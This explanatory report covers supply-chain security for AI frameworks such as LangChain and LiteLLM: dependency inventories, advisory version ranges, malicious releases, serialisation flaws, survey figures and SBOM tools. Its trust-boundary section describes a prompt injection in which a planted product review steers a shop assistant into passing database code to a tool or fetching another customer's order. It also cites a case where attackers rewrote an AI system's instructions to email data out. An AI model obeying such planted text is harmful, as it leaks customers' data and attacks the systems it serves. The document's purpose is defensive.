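# AI framework supply-chain security: inventory, versions, trust boundaries and serialisation

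## What AI frameworks do and what an advisory asks of their users

An AI framework is a software library or server that connects a language model to an application's data, tools and memory, or that runs the model. Widely used examples are LangChain and its companion LangGraph, Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, and LiteLLM, which gives programs a single interface to many companies' models. All are open source, and developers install them from public registries, so a company that builds on one runs code that outsiders wrote and continue to change. When somebody finds a flaw, the maintainers or a security database publish an advisory, a public notice of the problem that usually includes an identifying number and the range of affected versions. Every company that uses the framework then has to work out whether the flaw affects it and what to change.

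### One request through a support assistant

Suppose an online shop runs a small support assistant, written in Python with LangChain and LangGraph. A customer asks whether order 4417 has shipped and whether they can still return it. The model has neither the shop's returns policy nor the order's status, so the framework has to fetch both.

The web application passes the customer's text to an agent, the component that directs the chat model, tools, retriever and memory in LangChain's *Component architecture*. An embedding model turns the question into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the retriever searches a vector store for passages with similar vectors. The shop loaded its help pages into that store beforehand, and the search finds the returns policy among them.

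Next, the chat-model component calls the model by sending its provider a list of messages containing the shop's standing instructions, any earlier conversation, the policy and the new question. The request must include an API key, a kind of password that identifies the paying account. Most examples in LangChain's *Models* keep this key in an environment variable, a named value that a program receives from its surroundings when it starts. Each provider has its own integration package.

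The model has no connection to the order database, so the shop's developer has written a tool, an ordinary function called `look_up_order`. The framework sends the model a description of this tool. According to LangChain's *Tools*, the model determines when to call a tool and with what arguments. Here its reply contains the tool's name and the number 4417. The framework runs the function, which logs in to the order database, and returns the result to the model as another message. The model then writes the answer.

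The system keeps two records of the exchange. A LangGraph component called a checkpointer saves the state of the conversation as a checkpoint, so the customer can resume it later. LangChain recommends using a PostgreSQL database for this in production, because the in-memory version loses everything when the program restarts. The shop has also turned on tracing, which sends a log to LangSmith, LangChain's monitoring service. According to LangChain's *LangSmith Observability*, a trace covers every step from the user's input to the final response, including tool calls. Turning on tracing requires setting a few environment variables but no new code.

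| Step | Component | Data it handles | Secret it uses |
| - | - | - | - |
| User text | Agent | The customer's question | None of its own |
| Retrieved document | Embedding model, retriever, vector store | The question and the help pages | Embedding provider's key, vector store password |
| Model call | Chat model | Instructions, history, policy, question | Model provider's key |
| Tool call | `look_up_order` | An order number from the model, an order record from the database | Order database password |
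| Stored history | Checkpointer | The whole conversation | History database password |
| Log | Tracing | Every step above | LangSmith key |

The last column shows what each component needs, but each component can reach more than that. In a small application like this one, all the components run in a single process, and any code in that process can read its environment variables. A fault in the retriever's package can therefore expose the order database password.

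### Packages, versions and advisories

Developers obtain a framework as packages, units of published code that an installer downloads from a registry (PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript). LangChain's *Architecture* describes the framework as several packages, including a core package that defines what a chat model, a vector store or a tool is. The shop's developer listed `langchain` and `langchain-openai` in the project's requirements, which makes them direct dependencies. Both need `langchain-core`, so the installer fetched that as well. It is a transitive dependency, a package present only because another package needs it.

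That distinction mattered in December 2025, when LangChain disclosed a flaw in `langchain-core` that could let attackers steal secrets through crafted model output. Cyata (2025), the security company whose researcher Yarden Porat found the flaw, advised users of any LangChain package to check which version of `langchain-core` was actually installed in their production systems.

Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, traced the libraries behind 3,859 applications on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and demonstrations. The applications' requirement files named 6,089 libraries, counting each version separately, and those libraries required another 2,773. Dependency chains were most often seven packages deep, and the deepest reached fifteen. About half the applications (49%) relied on a library with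 a known vulnerability, and some 70% of those applications could have reduced the risk by updating. Nearly two thirds of the applications had 50 likes or fewer, so the figures are a poor guide to what companies run in production. The study also did not test whether applications ran the affected versions in a way that lets an attacker reach the flaw, so it does not show how many were exposed.

Users can tell whether a version is affected from its number. By a common convention, the first part of the number rises when a release may break programs that rely on it, the second when it adds features, and the third when it only fixes faults. LangChain's maintainers fixed the December flaw in two versions, 0.3.81 for the older line of releases and 1.2.5 for the newer one. AhnLab's *LangChain Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-68664)* lists everything below 0.3.81 as affected, and everything from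 1.0.0 up to but not including 1.2.5. Installers compare version numbers part by part, not as decimals, so 0.3.9 is older than 0.3.81 and is affected. A team that checked only for "0.3.81 or later" would wrongly clear version 1.1.0, which falls in the second affected range.

An advisory supplies these ranges in a form that software can read. Each vulnerability advisory in the database of the code-hosting company GitHub lists the affected range, the earliest fixed version and a severity level, and sometimes a workaround for people who cannot update yet. The severity level comes from a standard scoring system that runs to 10. The LangChain flaw scored 9.3, or "critical", in *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), a record in OSV, an open database that collects advisories in a common format. GitHub also shows the estimated probability that somebody will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Neither number reflects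 how a given company uses the package.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a flaw so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same one. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that somebody can exploit to harm its confidentiality, integrity or availability. In practice, one flaw has several names. The LangChain flaw is CVE-2025-68664, but it is GHSA-c67j-w6g6-q2cm at GitHub and PYSEC-2026-373 in the Python community's advisory database, where the record dates from June 2026, six months after the disclosure. The closely related flaw in LangChain's JavaScript edition has its own CVE number.

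### Flawed releases and malicious releases

The December flaw was an unintentional weakness in code that LangChain's maintainers meant to publish. A malicious release, by contrast, is a version of a legitimate package that an attacker has published with harmful code in it. This happened to LiteLLM on 24 March 2026, when two credential-stealing versions were available on PyPI for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security townhall updates*.

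To exploit a flawed release, an attacker has to find an application that runs it and get hostile data to the vulnerable code. Most companies have some time to act, and installing the fixed version removes the flaw. By contrast, the harmful code in a malicious release runs when somebody installs the package or starts a program, and it can copy every secret it can access before anyone has read a notice. Replacing the package afterwards does not make those secrets safe again. OSV's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026), the advisory on the March releases, therefore asks anyone who installed and ran them to assume that the credentials available to LiteLLM had leaked. In practice that means issuing new keys and cancelling the old ones.

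GitHub's documentation describes malware advisories as having no fixed version, because no version of the package is safe. That is true of a package an attacker created under a name resembling a popular one, but not of LiteLLM. Its team checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering, so users could go back to one of those.

Updating quickly shortens the time that a known flaw stays open, but it raises the chance of installing a malicious release in its first hours. Douglas (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API*, writes that databases classify most malicious packages within three days, and recommends setting npm to install only updates at least that old. Without exceptions, this setting would also delay an urgent fix by three days.

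A company that watches only for CVE numbers may miss a malicious release. The CVE Program's rules forbid treating general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. They allow, but do not require, a number for a product that somebody has altered to make it malicious. Malicious packages have their own identifiers, which begin with "MAL-". According to GitHub's *How we took malware advisories beyond npm*, people check the package names, version ranges and severity in GitHub's reviewed vulnerability advisories before publication, but malware advisories go out without human review because hours matter when a package is stealing credentials. In the LiteLLM case, OSV's *MAL-2026-2144* (2026) dates from 36 minutes after the first malicious upload, and the GitHub-reviewed advisory dates from the following afternoon. Publishing faster also means that some malware reports turn out to be wrong and their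 publishers withdraw them. In 2026 GitHub extended its malware alerts from npm to eight package ecosystems, including PyPI, but each user has to switch them on.

### Serialisation

The LangChain flaw arose in code that stores and reloads data, which every framework with a memory has to do. A running program holds its data as live objects. For example, the assistant's code can subtract the dispatch date of order 4417, which is an object, from today's date to check whether the return period has ended. A database or file holds only text or bytes. Serialisation converts the object into that form, and deserialisation rebuilds the object from it.

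JSON, the most common text format for the purpose, has numbers, strings and lists but no dates. A program that wants its date back can add a marker:

```json
{"order": 4417, "shipped": {"type": "date", "value": "2026-12-01"}}
```

When the program reads this line, it uses the `"type": "date"` marker to build a date object. Without the marker, it would read the date as ten characters of text, and the subtraction would fail. LangGraph also has to preserve data types each time it saves a conversation. According to LangChain's documentation, the default checkpoint serialiser uses a compact binary format and handles dates as well as the framework's own object types.

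The reading code builds whatever the marker describes. That is harmless for a date, but some formats can also describe objects that open a network connection as soon as they are created, or that run code later. With those formats, anyone who can write the marker can influence what the program does when it reads it. LangChain warns that an attacker with write access to the checkpoint database may be able to make code run when the application loads the data. An attacker could exploit the December flaw without database access, because the hostile structure could arrive in the model's own output.

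### Trust boundaries and prompt injection

A trust boundary is a point where data from a source that may be hostile reaches code that acts on it. Web developers have long treated customer forms as trust boundaries. In the support assistant, the customer's words go to the model and the model's output goes to the code, so developers can easily mistake that output for the shop's own data.

Prompt injection makes it unsafe to trust the arguments a model supplies to a tool. It is text that reaches the model from a user, a document or a web page and steers its output as an attacker wishes. Suppose a shop's assistant can call a function named `look_up_order` and retrieves product reviews from a vector store. An attacker posts a review that instructs the assistant to call `look_up_order` with a fragment of database code in place of an order number. When another customer asks about the product, the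 retriever fetches the review and passes it to the model. If the model follows the instruction, the framework handles the result as an ordinary tool call. If the function then inserts the argument directly into a database query, the database runs the fragment.

A function that accepts only whole numbers would stop this attack, but a customer could still get the model to look up order 4418, which belongs to somebody else. To prevent that, the function has to get the customer's identity from the application, not from the model. LangChain's page on tools has examples of both designs. In one, the function reads the user's ID from data that the application sets for each run, and that parameter is hidden from the model. In another, the model fills in the user's ID. The page also has a sample calculator that passes the model's text to Python's `eval`, which executes any expression it receives. The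 sample is meant to show how to describe a tool, but if a developer copied it into a product, a successful prompt injection could run code.

Cyata's rule is that "LLM output is an untrusted input." The company also applies it to tool results, retrieved documents, message history and the less visible metadata fields that accompany a model's reply. Some of this data is loaded again long after the request. For example, a hostile reply that the checkpointer saves today passes through the deserialiser again when the customer resumes the conversation next week.

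It is hard to say how often such attacks succeed. Among 50 problems that Ma and colleagues confirmed from public discussions of Hugging Face applications, only four involved prompt injection, and nearly three quarters were conventional security holes or privacy leaks. Prompt injection may be undercounted, though, because users report only what they notice and may not notice an injection.

### Four questions

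After the LangChain disclosure, Porat listed four questions that he thought most organisations could not answer "quickly and confidently": where they use agents, which versions run in production, which services can reach sensitive secrets, and where model output crosses those boundaries. Cyata sells tools for answering these questions, and Porat cites no survey to support "most", so the claim is the judgement of a vendor who knows the field. The questions are still good, and even the small shop would have to do some work to answer them.

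Everyone at the shop knows about the assistant on the website, but fewer people may know about the copy a developer left running for tests, or the nightly job that summarises complaints with the same packages. The requirements list names `langchain` but not the version of `langchain-core` that the installer picked on the day of the build. The assistant's process holds at least five secrets, most of them unrelated to calling a model. The model's output reaches a database query, a stored history and an outside logging service.

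For a flaw like LangChain's, the shop needs all four answers, and the one about model output often determines whether running an affected version exposes it to attack. That answer hardly matters for a malicious release, because the harmful code runs regardless of what the model outputs. The shop then needs to know which machines installed the bad version, including build servers and developers' laptops, and which secrets were accessible from each.

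## Why organisations lose track of the frameworks they run

The online shop has one assistant, so its staff could probably find every copy of LangChain within a day. A company with hundreds of applications has a harder job, because frameworks can end up on its machines without appearing in any of its records.

### How frameworks arrive unrecorded

Organisations sometimes run a framework that none of their developers chose. Suppose a developer installs a package that summarises contracts, and that package needs `langchain-core`. The project's requirements name only the summariser, and the developer's own code never mentions LangChain, so searching the company's code for "langchain" finds nothing. Tracing the whole dependency chain, as Ma and colleagues did for Hugging Face applications, would reveal it. This is especially worthwhile for LangChain, which had 24 critical vulnerabilities in their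 data, more than any other library except the imaging package Pillow.

Other frameworks arrive with an experiment. A data scientist tries LangChain in a notebook, a document that mixes runnable code with text and results. It works, so she adds a simple web page with Gradio, a toolkit for sharing demonstrations, and sends the link to customer service. A month later the team uses it every day. The code has never been through the company's build pipeline, the automated steps that test and package software before release, and that is where many companies scan for vulnerable packages. Bypassing the pipeline seems to be common. Harness' *The State of Agent DLC 2026* (2026) draws on a July 2026 survey in which organisations already running AI agents sent an average of 53% of agent-related changes through a standard pipeline, and more than a third of them sent less than half.

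Software on developers' own machines is even harder to track. According to Splunk's *From Discovery to Defense*, an ordinary laptop with 16 GB of memory can run a small language model using free programs such as Ollama, so employees can install one without asking the purchasing or security department. Splunk describes an employee of a well-known company who downloaded what appeared to be an extension for ComfyUI, an image-generation tool. The download contained malware that stole credentials and gave attackers access to the company's internal messages and confidential files. Editor plugins can also install packages, which is how the malicious LiteLLM release reached one developer in March 2026.

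Splunk publishes searches that look for AI frameworks by name in Windows logs. They work well for Ollama, which runs as `ollama.exe`. LangChain is a library that runs inside an ordinary Python process, so the searches find it only if "langchain" appears in the command that started the process.

An organisation can lose track of a framework even after recording it. Many companies deploy software as container images, which bundle an application with all its packages as they were at build time. Suppose the shop built the image for its nightly complaints job in November 2025, with `langchain-core` 0.3.80. In January a developer updates the requirements file to a fixed version but does not rebuild the image. A scan of the source code now reports the fixed version, while the job still runs the vulnerable one. Orca Security, which sells cloud scanning, found that 77% of organisations had left serious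 container vulnerabilities unpatched for over 90 days, according to BriefGlance's *Orca Security Report Highlights Critical Gaps in AI and Cloud Security*. Some of those organisations may have known about the old images but lacked the time to rebuild them.

AI coding agents now add packages too. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an estimate that about 29% of GitHub repositories had adopted them by February 2026. An agent that needs to call a model may add a framework to the requirements file, and a reviewer who checks only that the tests pass may approve it without noticing that the company has a new supplier. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 changes to dependencies in 2,807 popular GitHub repositories. Agents made 53,277 of the changes, and 45% of those added a dependency. When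 agents added or updated a package, they chose a version with an already published vulnerability 2.46% of the time, against 1.64% for people. A patched version was available in 87% of the cases where an agent chose a vulnerable one.

That difference is small, and Singla and colleagues caution that the agents and the people may have done different tasks. The agents also predate January 2026, so current ones may choose better. For an inventory, the number of additions matters more than the error rate. The data do not show how many of the additions were necessary.

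Finally, the knowledge is often split between teams. A data scientist picks the framework, an engineer deploys it, and the security team reads the advisories. Harness asked where organisations record who owns an agent. The most common answer, at 30%, was a central AI inventory tool. The rest used developer portals, custom lists, compliance systems and other places, including 8% that used a README, the introductory text file in a code repository. A security analyst with an urgent advisory would have to know which of these to check.

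### What the surveys measured

Harness' *The AI Security Blind Spot* reports that 62% of respondents said they "have no way to tell where LLMs are in use across their organization". Harness, which sells software-delivery and security tools, commissioned Sapio Research to survey 500 people responsible for securing AI-based applications, 200 in the United States and 100 each in Britain, France and Germany. The figure is a share of security staff, though it is widely repeated as a share of organisations. It also concerns models rather than frameworks. A team could know every model it calls and still not know which version of `langchain-core` makes the calls.

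The answers are hard to take literally, because respondents also said how they identify where their organisations use language models. 63% monitor access controls for AI agents, 59% monitor API traffic and 57% carry out inventory checks with developers. If the same 500 people answered both questions, at least a quarter of them said they had no way to tell and also named a way. They probably meant that their methods miss things, which is a much weaker claim. More than half of these security teams do ask their developers, which contradicts the explanation in VentureBeat, which repeats the 62% figure and says the gap exists because nobody asked.

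The wording probably also raised the figure. In the same survey, 66% said they were "flying blind" in securing AI applications, and 75% called the threats "a whole new kettle of fish". Sapio seems to have given respondents these statements and asked whether they agreed, and people tend to agree with statements put to them.

The Harness report gives three answers for when developers tell security about an AI project: 34% before starting, 53% before going live, and 14% only after launch or after an incident. These add up to roughly 100%, so they can be read as separate groups, with 87% of developers telling security before launch. The press release from Harness (2025) makes the result look worse by saying that only 34% notify security before starting and "just 53% before going live".

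Harness does not appear to have repeated the 62% question in 2026. Its July 2026 survey, again by Sapio, covered 700 engineers and technology leaders at companies with at least 1,000 employees that had already deployed agents. Of these respondents, 77% were confident that they had a complete inventory of every agent, language model and MCP server (a program that offers tools to models). Only 44% ran software to discover them, and 41% of the whole sample were confident without such software. Harness treats that confidence as unfounded, though a company with few agents could keep an accurate list by hand. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so they do not show that visibility improved. Harness could present either result as a reason to buy inventory tools.

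Other vendors' surveys give very different figures. The cloud-security company Wiz, which Google owns, surveyed 96 organisations with Gatepoint Research for *AI Is Everywhere—But Security Teams Are Still Catching Up*. A quarter of respondents lacked visibility into which AI services were running, according to Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026). Cycode's *The State of Product Security in the AI Era Report* put the share of organisations with visibility at only 19%. Estimates of the share without visibility therefore range from 25% to 81%, depending on the question and who answered it. Commercial interest alone does not explain the spread, since all three companies sell security tools.

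IBM's annual breach study is larger and more careful, but it doesn't measure whether organisations keep track of their frameworks. The Ponemon Institute conducts the research, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) covered 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The 13% is therefore a share of breached organisations, not of companies in general. Of those roughly 78 organisations, 97% said they had no AI access controls, which limit who and what may use an AI system. That figure doesn't show how many lacked a list of their frameworks, because a company can have strict access controls without such a list, or a list without the controls.

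Some less quoted results from the same study are more relevant to visibility. Of the 600 breached organisations, 8% did not know whether anyone had breached their AI systems. About 37% had a finished policy for governing AI, and only 34% of those regularly checked for AI that staff were using without approval, so roughly one breached organisation in eight had a policy and made these checks.

The next edition, IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), covered 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), so attackers often got in through the software around the model. According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, 92% of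 organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls, and only 40% of organisations used such controls on AI models. The comparison suggests that AI breaches are more common where controls are missing, which the 97% alone could not show. Companies may judge their controls more harshly after a breach, though, and the rise from 13% to over 20% may partly reflect growing use of AI.

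### Counting software instead of asking people

Wiz scanned the configuration of hundreds of thousands of cloud environments during 2025 and found self-hosted AI software in at least 90% of them. About 63% of organisations hosted models themselves, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports, and 68% of those got at least some of their models inside third-party software. For 18% of the self-hosting organisations, or about one in nine of all those Wiz observed, third-party software was the only source of models, so they may host a model without anyone there having decided to.

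Figures for individual frameworks are lower but still substantial. LiteLLM was present in 36% of cloud environments in March 2026, according to Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026). *2026 State of Agentic AI Adoption* (2026), which uses customer data from the security company Snyk, reports that 20.4% of active organisations had adopted agent frameworks such as LangChain. Both companies observe only their own customers, who have already bought a scanner and may be better informed than most organisations.

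In an independent academic study, *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) used FOFA, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to look for 15 programs that run or support language models. By 20 April 2025 they had found 320,102 publicly reachable services. Nearly half (155,423) were Ollama, which has no login by default. They also found 24,531 Jupyter notebooks and 9,729 Gradio pages, so experiments do end up on public servers. More than 210,000 of the services had no valid domain name, which makes their owners harder to identify.

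The count is too broad because it includes hobbyists and universities, and because Jupyter has many uses unrelated to language models. It is also too narrow because it leaves out everything behind a company firewall and misses LangChain, which has no network port or start page of its own.

Scanners and internet searches can't show whether a company knows about the software they find. It may run LiteLLM deliberately and keep good records of it. Signs of neglect are better evidence that a company has lost track. Wiz found that nearly one in ten public LiteLLM servers still accepted the default key, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026). A team actively maintaining such a server would probably have changed the key.

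The headline percentages are therefore unreliable, because the vendors publishing them profit from alarming figures. Nobody has a sound estimate of how many organisations cannot find their AI frameworks, and Porat's "most" remains a guess. The evidence for the causes is much less open to this objection. Ma and colleagues documented deep dependency chains, Singla and colleagues documented additions by coding agents, and Hou and colleagues documented servers that appeared forgotten. None of them had a product to promote. Wiz does sell a product, but its finding that models arrive inside other software rests on observed configurations. The best evidence that these conditions leave organisations unable to answer an advisory comes from an earlier case that did not involve AI.

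### What Log4j had already shown

Log4j is a free Java library that records what a program does. In December 2021 its maintainers disclosed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker who got specially written text into a log message could run code on the server. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board gathered information from nearly 80 organisations and individuals about what happened next.

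The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) describes difficulties, most of which would be familiar to a LangChain user. Developers had built Log4j into thousands of other packages, and people who used those packages, directly or through other software, often did not know it was there. Like most open-source projects, Log4j had no "customer list", so its maintainers could not notify its users. Companies also had to wait for suppliers to investigate their own products. Researchers kept finding flaws, and the recommended version changed from 2.15.0 to 2.17.1 in under three weeks, so a team that had already located every copy had to check the versions again.

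One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response, about a year's work for 16 people. Attacks seem to have done less damage than experts had feared. The Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure, although it noted that nobody collects such reports centrally. For many organisations, then, the main harm from not knowing what they ran was the time spent searching and the delay to other work.

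The Board spoke with groups representing organisations that used software bills of materials (SBOMs), which are machine-readable lists of the components in a piece of software. None reported having found vulnerable copies of Log4j with SBOMs, although the lists should have shortened that search. They described components inconsistently and often lacked version numbers. Some of these problems persist. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute later compared 243 SBOMs that 21 vendors' tools had produced for the same software, and VentureBeat reports that the number of components varied significantly. The Board found that only a few organisations knew where they used Log4j and had staff and procedures ready to act on that knowledge, and these organisations coped best.

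The Board also predicted that vulnerable versions would remain in use for a decade or longer, and Orca was still finding them in 2026. The wider problem of outdated packages has little to do with AI either. According to Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026), 86% of organisations host third-party packages of some kind with critical vulnerabilities.

Organisations have to search more places for AI frameworks because data scientists and other staff install them outside the usual release process, and coding agents add them to projects. The inventory also has to include models. An ordinary package is fixed when developers build the application, but many programs download their model when they start, as VentureBeat points out. A container image's package list may therefore be complete and still not identify the model that the application runs.

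AI frameworks can also concentrate more secrets in one place. A LiteLLM server can hold the keys to more than 100 model providers, whereas Log4j was a logging library. If an attacker publishes a malicious release of such a package, organisations don't have weeks to search for it. Software outside AI faces the same danger. A campaign called ShaiHulud 2.0 affected 796 npm packages, according to BriefGlance.

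The path of an attack can also be harder to follow. Attackers could exploit both the Log4j flaw and the LangChain flaw of December 2025 by influencing text that the software processed. Many companies that could not update Log4j at once set their firewalls to block requests containing the attack string. With LangChain, the dangerous structure may first appear in the model's reply, after the customer's harmless-looking request has passed the firewall. A company that knows where it runs `langchain-core` still has to find out where those replies go.

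## Building the inventory

To answer Porat's four questions, an inventory has to describe each place where a framework runs, as well as the packages the company uses. Much of this information already exists in build files, deployment settings and people's heads, so the work is collecting it and keeping it correct.

### What one record holds

The online shop might write this record for `langchain-core` in its support assistant:

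| Field | Entry | What it helps to answer |
| - | - | - |
| Package and installed version | `langchain-core` 1.2.5 | Which version runs |
| How it got there | Transitive: `langchain` and `langchain-openai` need it | What to change in order to update it |
| Service and environment | Support assistant, production | Where the framework runs |
| Owner | Web team | Who has to act |
| Secrets within reach | OpenAI key, LangSmith key, passwords for the vector store, order database and history database | What an attacker could steal |
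| Network reach | Any internet address, three internal databases | Where stolen data could go |
| Models and tools | OpenAI chat and embedding models, `look_up_order` | Where model output goes |
| Storage for state | PostgreSQL, through LangGraph's checkpointer | Which stored data the program reloads |
| Last seen | 1 December 2026, by image scan | Whether the record is still true |

The inventory records the version installed on the running system. A line such as `langchain>=1.0` in the requirements file sets only a minimum version, so the installer may choose a different one each time somebody rebuilds the assistant.

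The record names the secrets but leaves out their values, because an inventory containing working passwords would be a target for theft. It covers every secret the process can read, including those LangChain never uses, because a malicious release could copy them all. Network access also matters because harmful code could send those secrets to any address. The assistant needs to contact only OpenAI, LangSmith and its three databases, but nothing stops it from contacting others.

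The last field gives a method as well as a date. If the next image scan does not find the assistant, somebody may have retired it or moved it to a machine the scanner does not cover.

Only the first two fields differ from package to package. The assistant probably contains dozens of packages, and nobody will fill in nine fields for each. It is easier to keep one record per service and environment, with an automatically generated package list attached. The developer's test copy and the nightly complaints job need their own records because they may run different versions and hold different secrets.

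Some entries will be unknown at first and should be marked that way. An empty owner field could mean either that the service has no owner or that nobody has asked. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gives similar advice in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which asks SBOM creators to state whether missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld.

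### What CycloneDX and SPDX can express

Two formats dominate for the package list: CycloneDX, from the software-security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Part of the assistant's list might look like this in CycloneDX:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "components": [
    {"type": "library", "bom-ref": "lc",
     "name": "langchain", "version": "1.2.0"},
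    {"type": "library", "bom-ref": "core",
     "name": "langchain-core", "version": "1.2.5",
     "purl": "pkg:pypi/langchain-core@1.2.5"},
    {"type": "machine-learning-model", "bom-ref": "chat",
     "name": "the provider's chat model"}
  ],
  "services": [{"bom-ref": "orders", "name": "order database"}],
  "dependencies": [{"ref": "lc", "dependsOn": ["core"]}]
}
```

The `purl`, or package URL, combines the registry, name and version in one identifier that vulnerability databases also use. The last line records that `langchain` needs `langchain-core`, which explains why the package is in the inventory.

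CISA's guidance lists 17 data fields for an SBOM, including each component's name, version, identifiers and dependencies. None covers an installation's owner, environment, secrets or network reach, because an SBOM describes only the software itself. The same image might run in production with five secrets and on a test server with none.

An AI-BOM extends the software inventory to models, datasets, prompts, tools and the links between them. CycloneDX and SPDX can each record some of this. CycloneDX 1.7, which Ecma International adopted as *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), covers services and machine learning models as well as software. SPDX 3.0 has separate sets of fields for AI systems and datasets.

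The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a voluntary list of 50 elements that an AI-BOM should contain. Of these, 23 describe models and datasets, including training methods, licences and the statistical properties of the data. These 23 elements are useful for checking where a model came from, but they rarely help with a flaw in LangChain, and an organisation that rents its model from a provider could not fill in most of them.

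The "system data flow" element is more relevant. It covers how data moves between components, which external services a system calls, and which protocols agents use to communicate. This is close to Porat's question about where model output goes. However, the G7 group accepts a link or a written description as an entry, so a company could comply with a diagram that software can't search. The list has no element for the secrets a system can read or the team that runs it.

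Recording prompts can also help after an attack. TechInformed reports a case described by Ian Swanson of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. Attackers got into an internal AI system and rewrote its standing instructions so that it sent data to an outside email account. Swanson argued that defenders with an AI-BOM could have compared the altered prompt with an earlier version. That works only if the AI-BOM contains the prompt's text or a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does.

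Few organisations seem to produce AI-BOMs yet. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes adoption as limited and names the manual effort of maintaining AI-BOMs as a significant barrier. Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco (2026) write in *AIGen* that automatic generators remain scarce. Both papers introduce their own generators, which is some reason to stress the gap, but the data from Hugging Face support their claims. Only 52% of the applications that Ma and colleagues studied named their models, and only 8% directly mentioned a dataset.

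Cisco has released a free scanner that searches code, container images and cloud accounts for models, agents, tools, prompts and secrets, and writes its results in either format. Tools like this may reduce the manual work, but evidence of their accuracy is hard to find. For answering advisories, a company gets most of the benefit from an ordinary SBOM plus hand-written entries for models, tools and data flow, starting with the services that hold the most valuable secrets. The formats are still changing. The CycloneDX project expects Ecma to approve version 2.0 in December 2026, and says this version will also describe what a system does with data.

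### Searching source code

The easiest place to look for frameworks is the company's source code. A manifest, such as Python's `requirements.txt`, lists the packages developers asked for, often without exact versions. A lockfile lists every package the installer selected, including transitive dependencies, with its exact version. A script with read access to all the repositories can collect both without accessing any running system.

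The shop's manifest does not list `langchain-core`, but a lockfile would record that package at version 1.2.5. Many Python projects have no lockfile. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, examined 243 popular Python projects and found lockfiles from the package manager Poetry in only 23. They then tried to generate the missing ones automatically. This worked for 42 of the 220 remaining Python projects (19%), compared with 532 of 552 Rust projects (96%).

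The figure is low partly because their script used only Poetry, one of several competing Python build systems. They expect other tools, such as uv and pip-tools, to handle the remaining projects. A team that knows its own project should also do better than a generic script.

Even a perfect lockfile lists only what a build should install. Searching repositories for lockfiles misses notebooks that nobody saved to a repository and packages that an administrator installed by hand. It also picks up abandoned projects that no longer run anywhere.

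### How far SBOM generators agree

Most companies will use an SBOM generator for this search instead of writing their own script. Several research groups have tested the popular ones, and the results for Python are poor.

Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, installed each of 200 popular Python projects in a clean environment and recorded the resulting packages and versions. They compared that list with the SBOMs that four generators produced from the source code.

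| Generator | Share of installed packages it listed | Share of its list that was really installed | Correct version, among installed packages it listed |
| - | - | - | - |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 66.4% | 44.4% | 69.8% |
| GitHub | 57.3% | 33.7% | 21.6% |
| Syft | 34.1% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Trivy | 32.3% | 20.3% | 27.4% |

Matching an advisory to an installed package requires both the right package and the right version. Multiplying the first and last columns roughly estimates how often a generator supplied both: about 46% of installed packages for Microsoft's tool and 9% for Trivy. The test is somewhat harsh on versions, because a requirement without a version number installs whichever release is newest that day, which a generator cannot determine from the file. But a security team reading the same SBOM would not know the installed version either.

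Generators also often disagree with each other. In *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran six tools on 3,287 projects in Python, Java and C/C++. On average, a pair of tools agreed on only 10% of Python packages. Excluding ScanCode, which found almost no dependencies, raises the average only to about 13%. The best pair agreed on 33%. When they repeated the test a year later with newer versions, average agreement was 8%.

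Bhuiyan and colleagues looked at 9,575 Python entries for which GitHub's SBOMs gave no version, and in 62% of cases the developers had not specified one in `requirements.txt`. *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem* (2024) found that some generators drop packages without an exact version, while others record a guessed one. Generators that read a program's code can also record the wrong package name, because the code may use a different name for the package. For example, code that uses `opencv-python` refers to it as `cv2`.

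Syft and Trivy agreed completely when Zhou and colleagues ran them on 65 Python lockfiles containing 1,997 dependencies. Both tools reported every package and version exactly as the lockfiles listed them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that earlier disagreements came from ambiguous input and not from the tools. That is convincing for versions, but they checked the results against the lockfiles themselves, so this doesn't show whether a lockfile matches the software in production.

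A lockfile also does not determine which packages belong in an SBOM. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, created fresh lockfiles for 2,050 JavaScript projects. Syft listed only 44% of the packages in them and Trivy 33%, mainly because both tools leave out many development dependencies, which programmers need to build and test a program but not to run it. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development packages. Leaving out development packages is reasonable when checking whether a flaw affects a live service, but not when responding to a malicious release, which can also steal secrets from a build server or a laptop.

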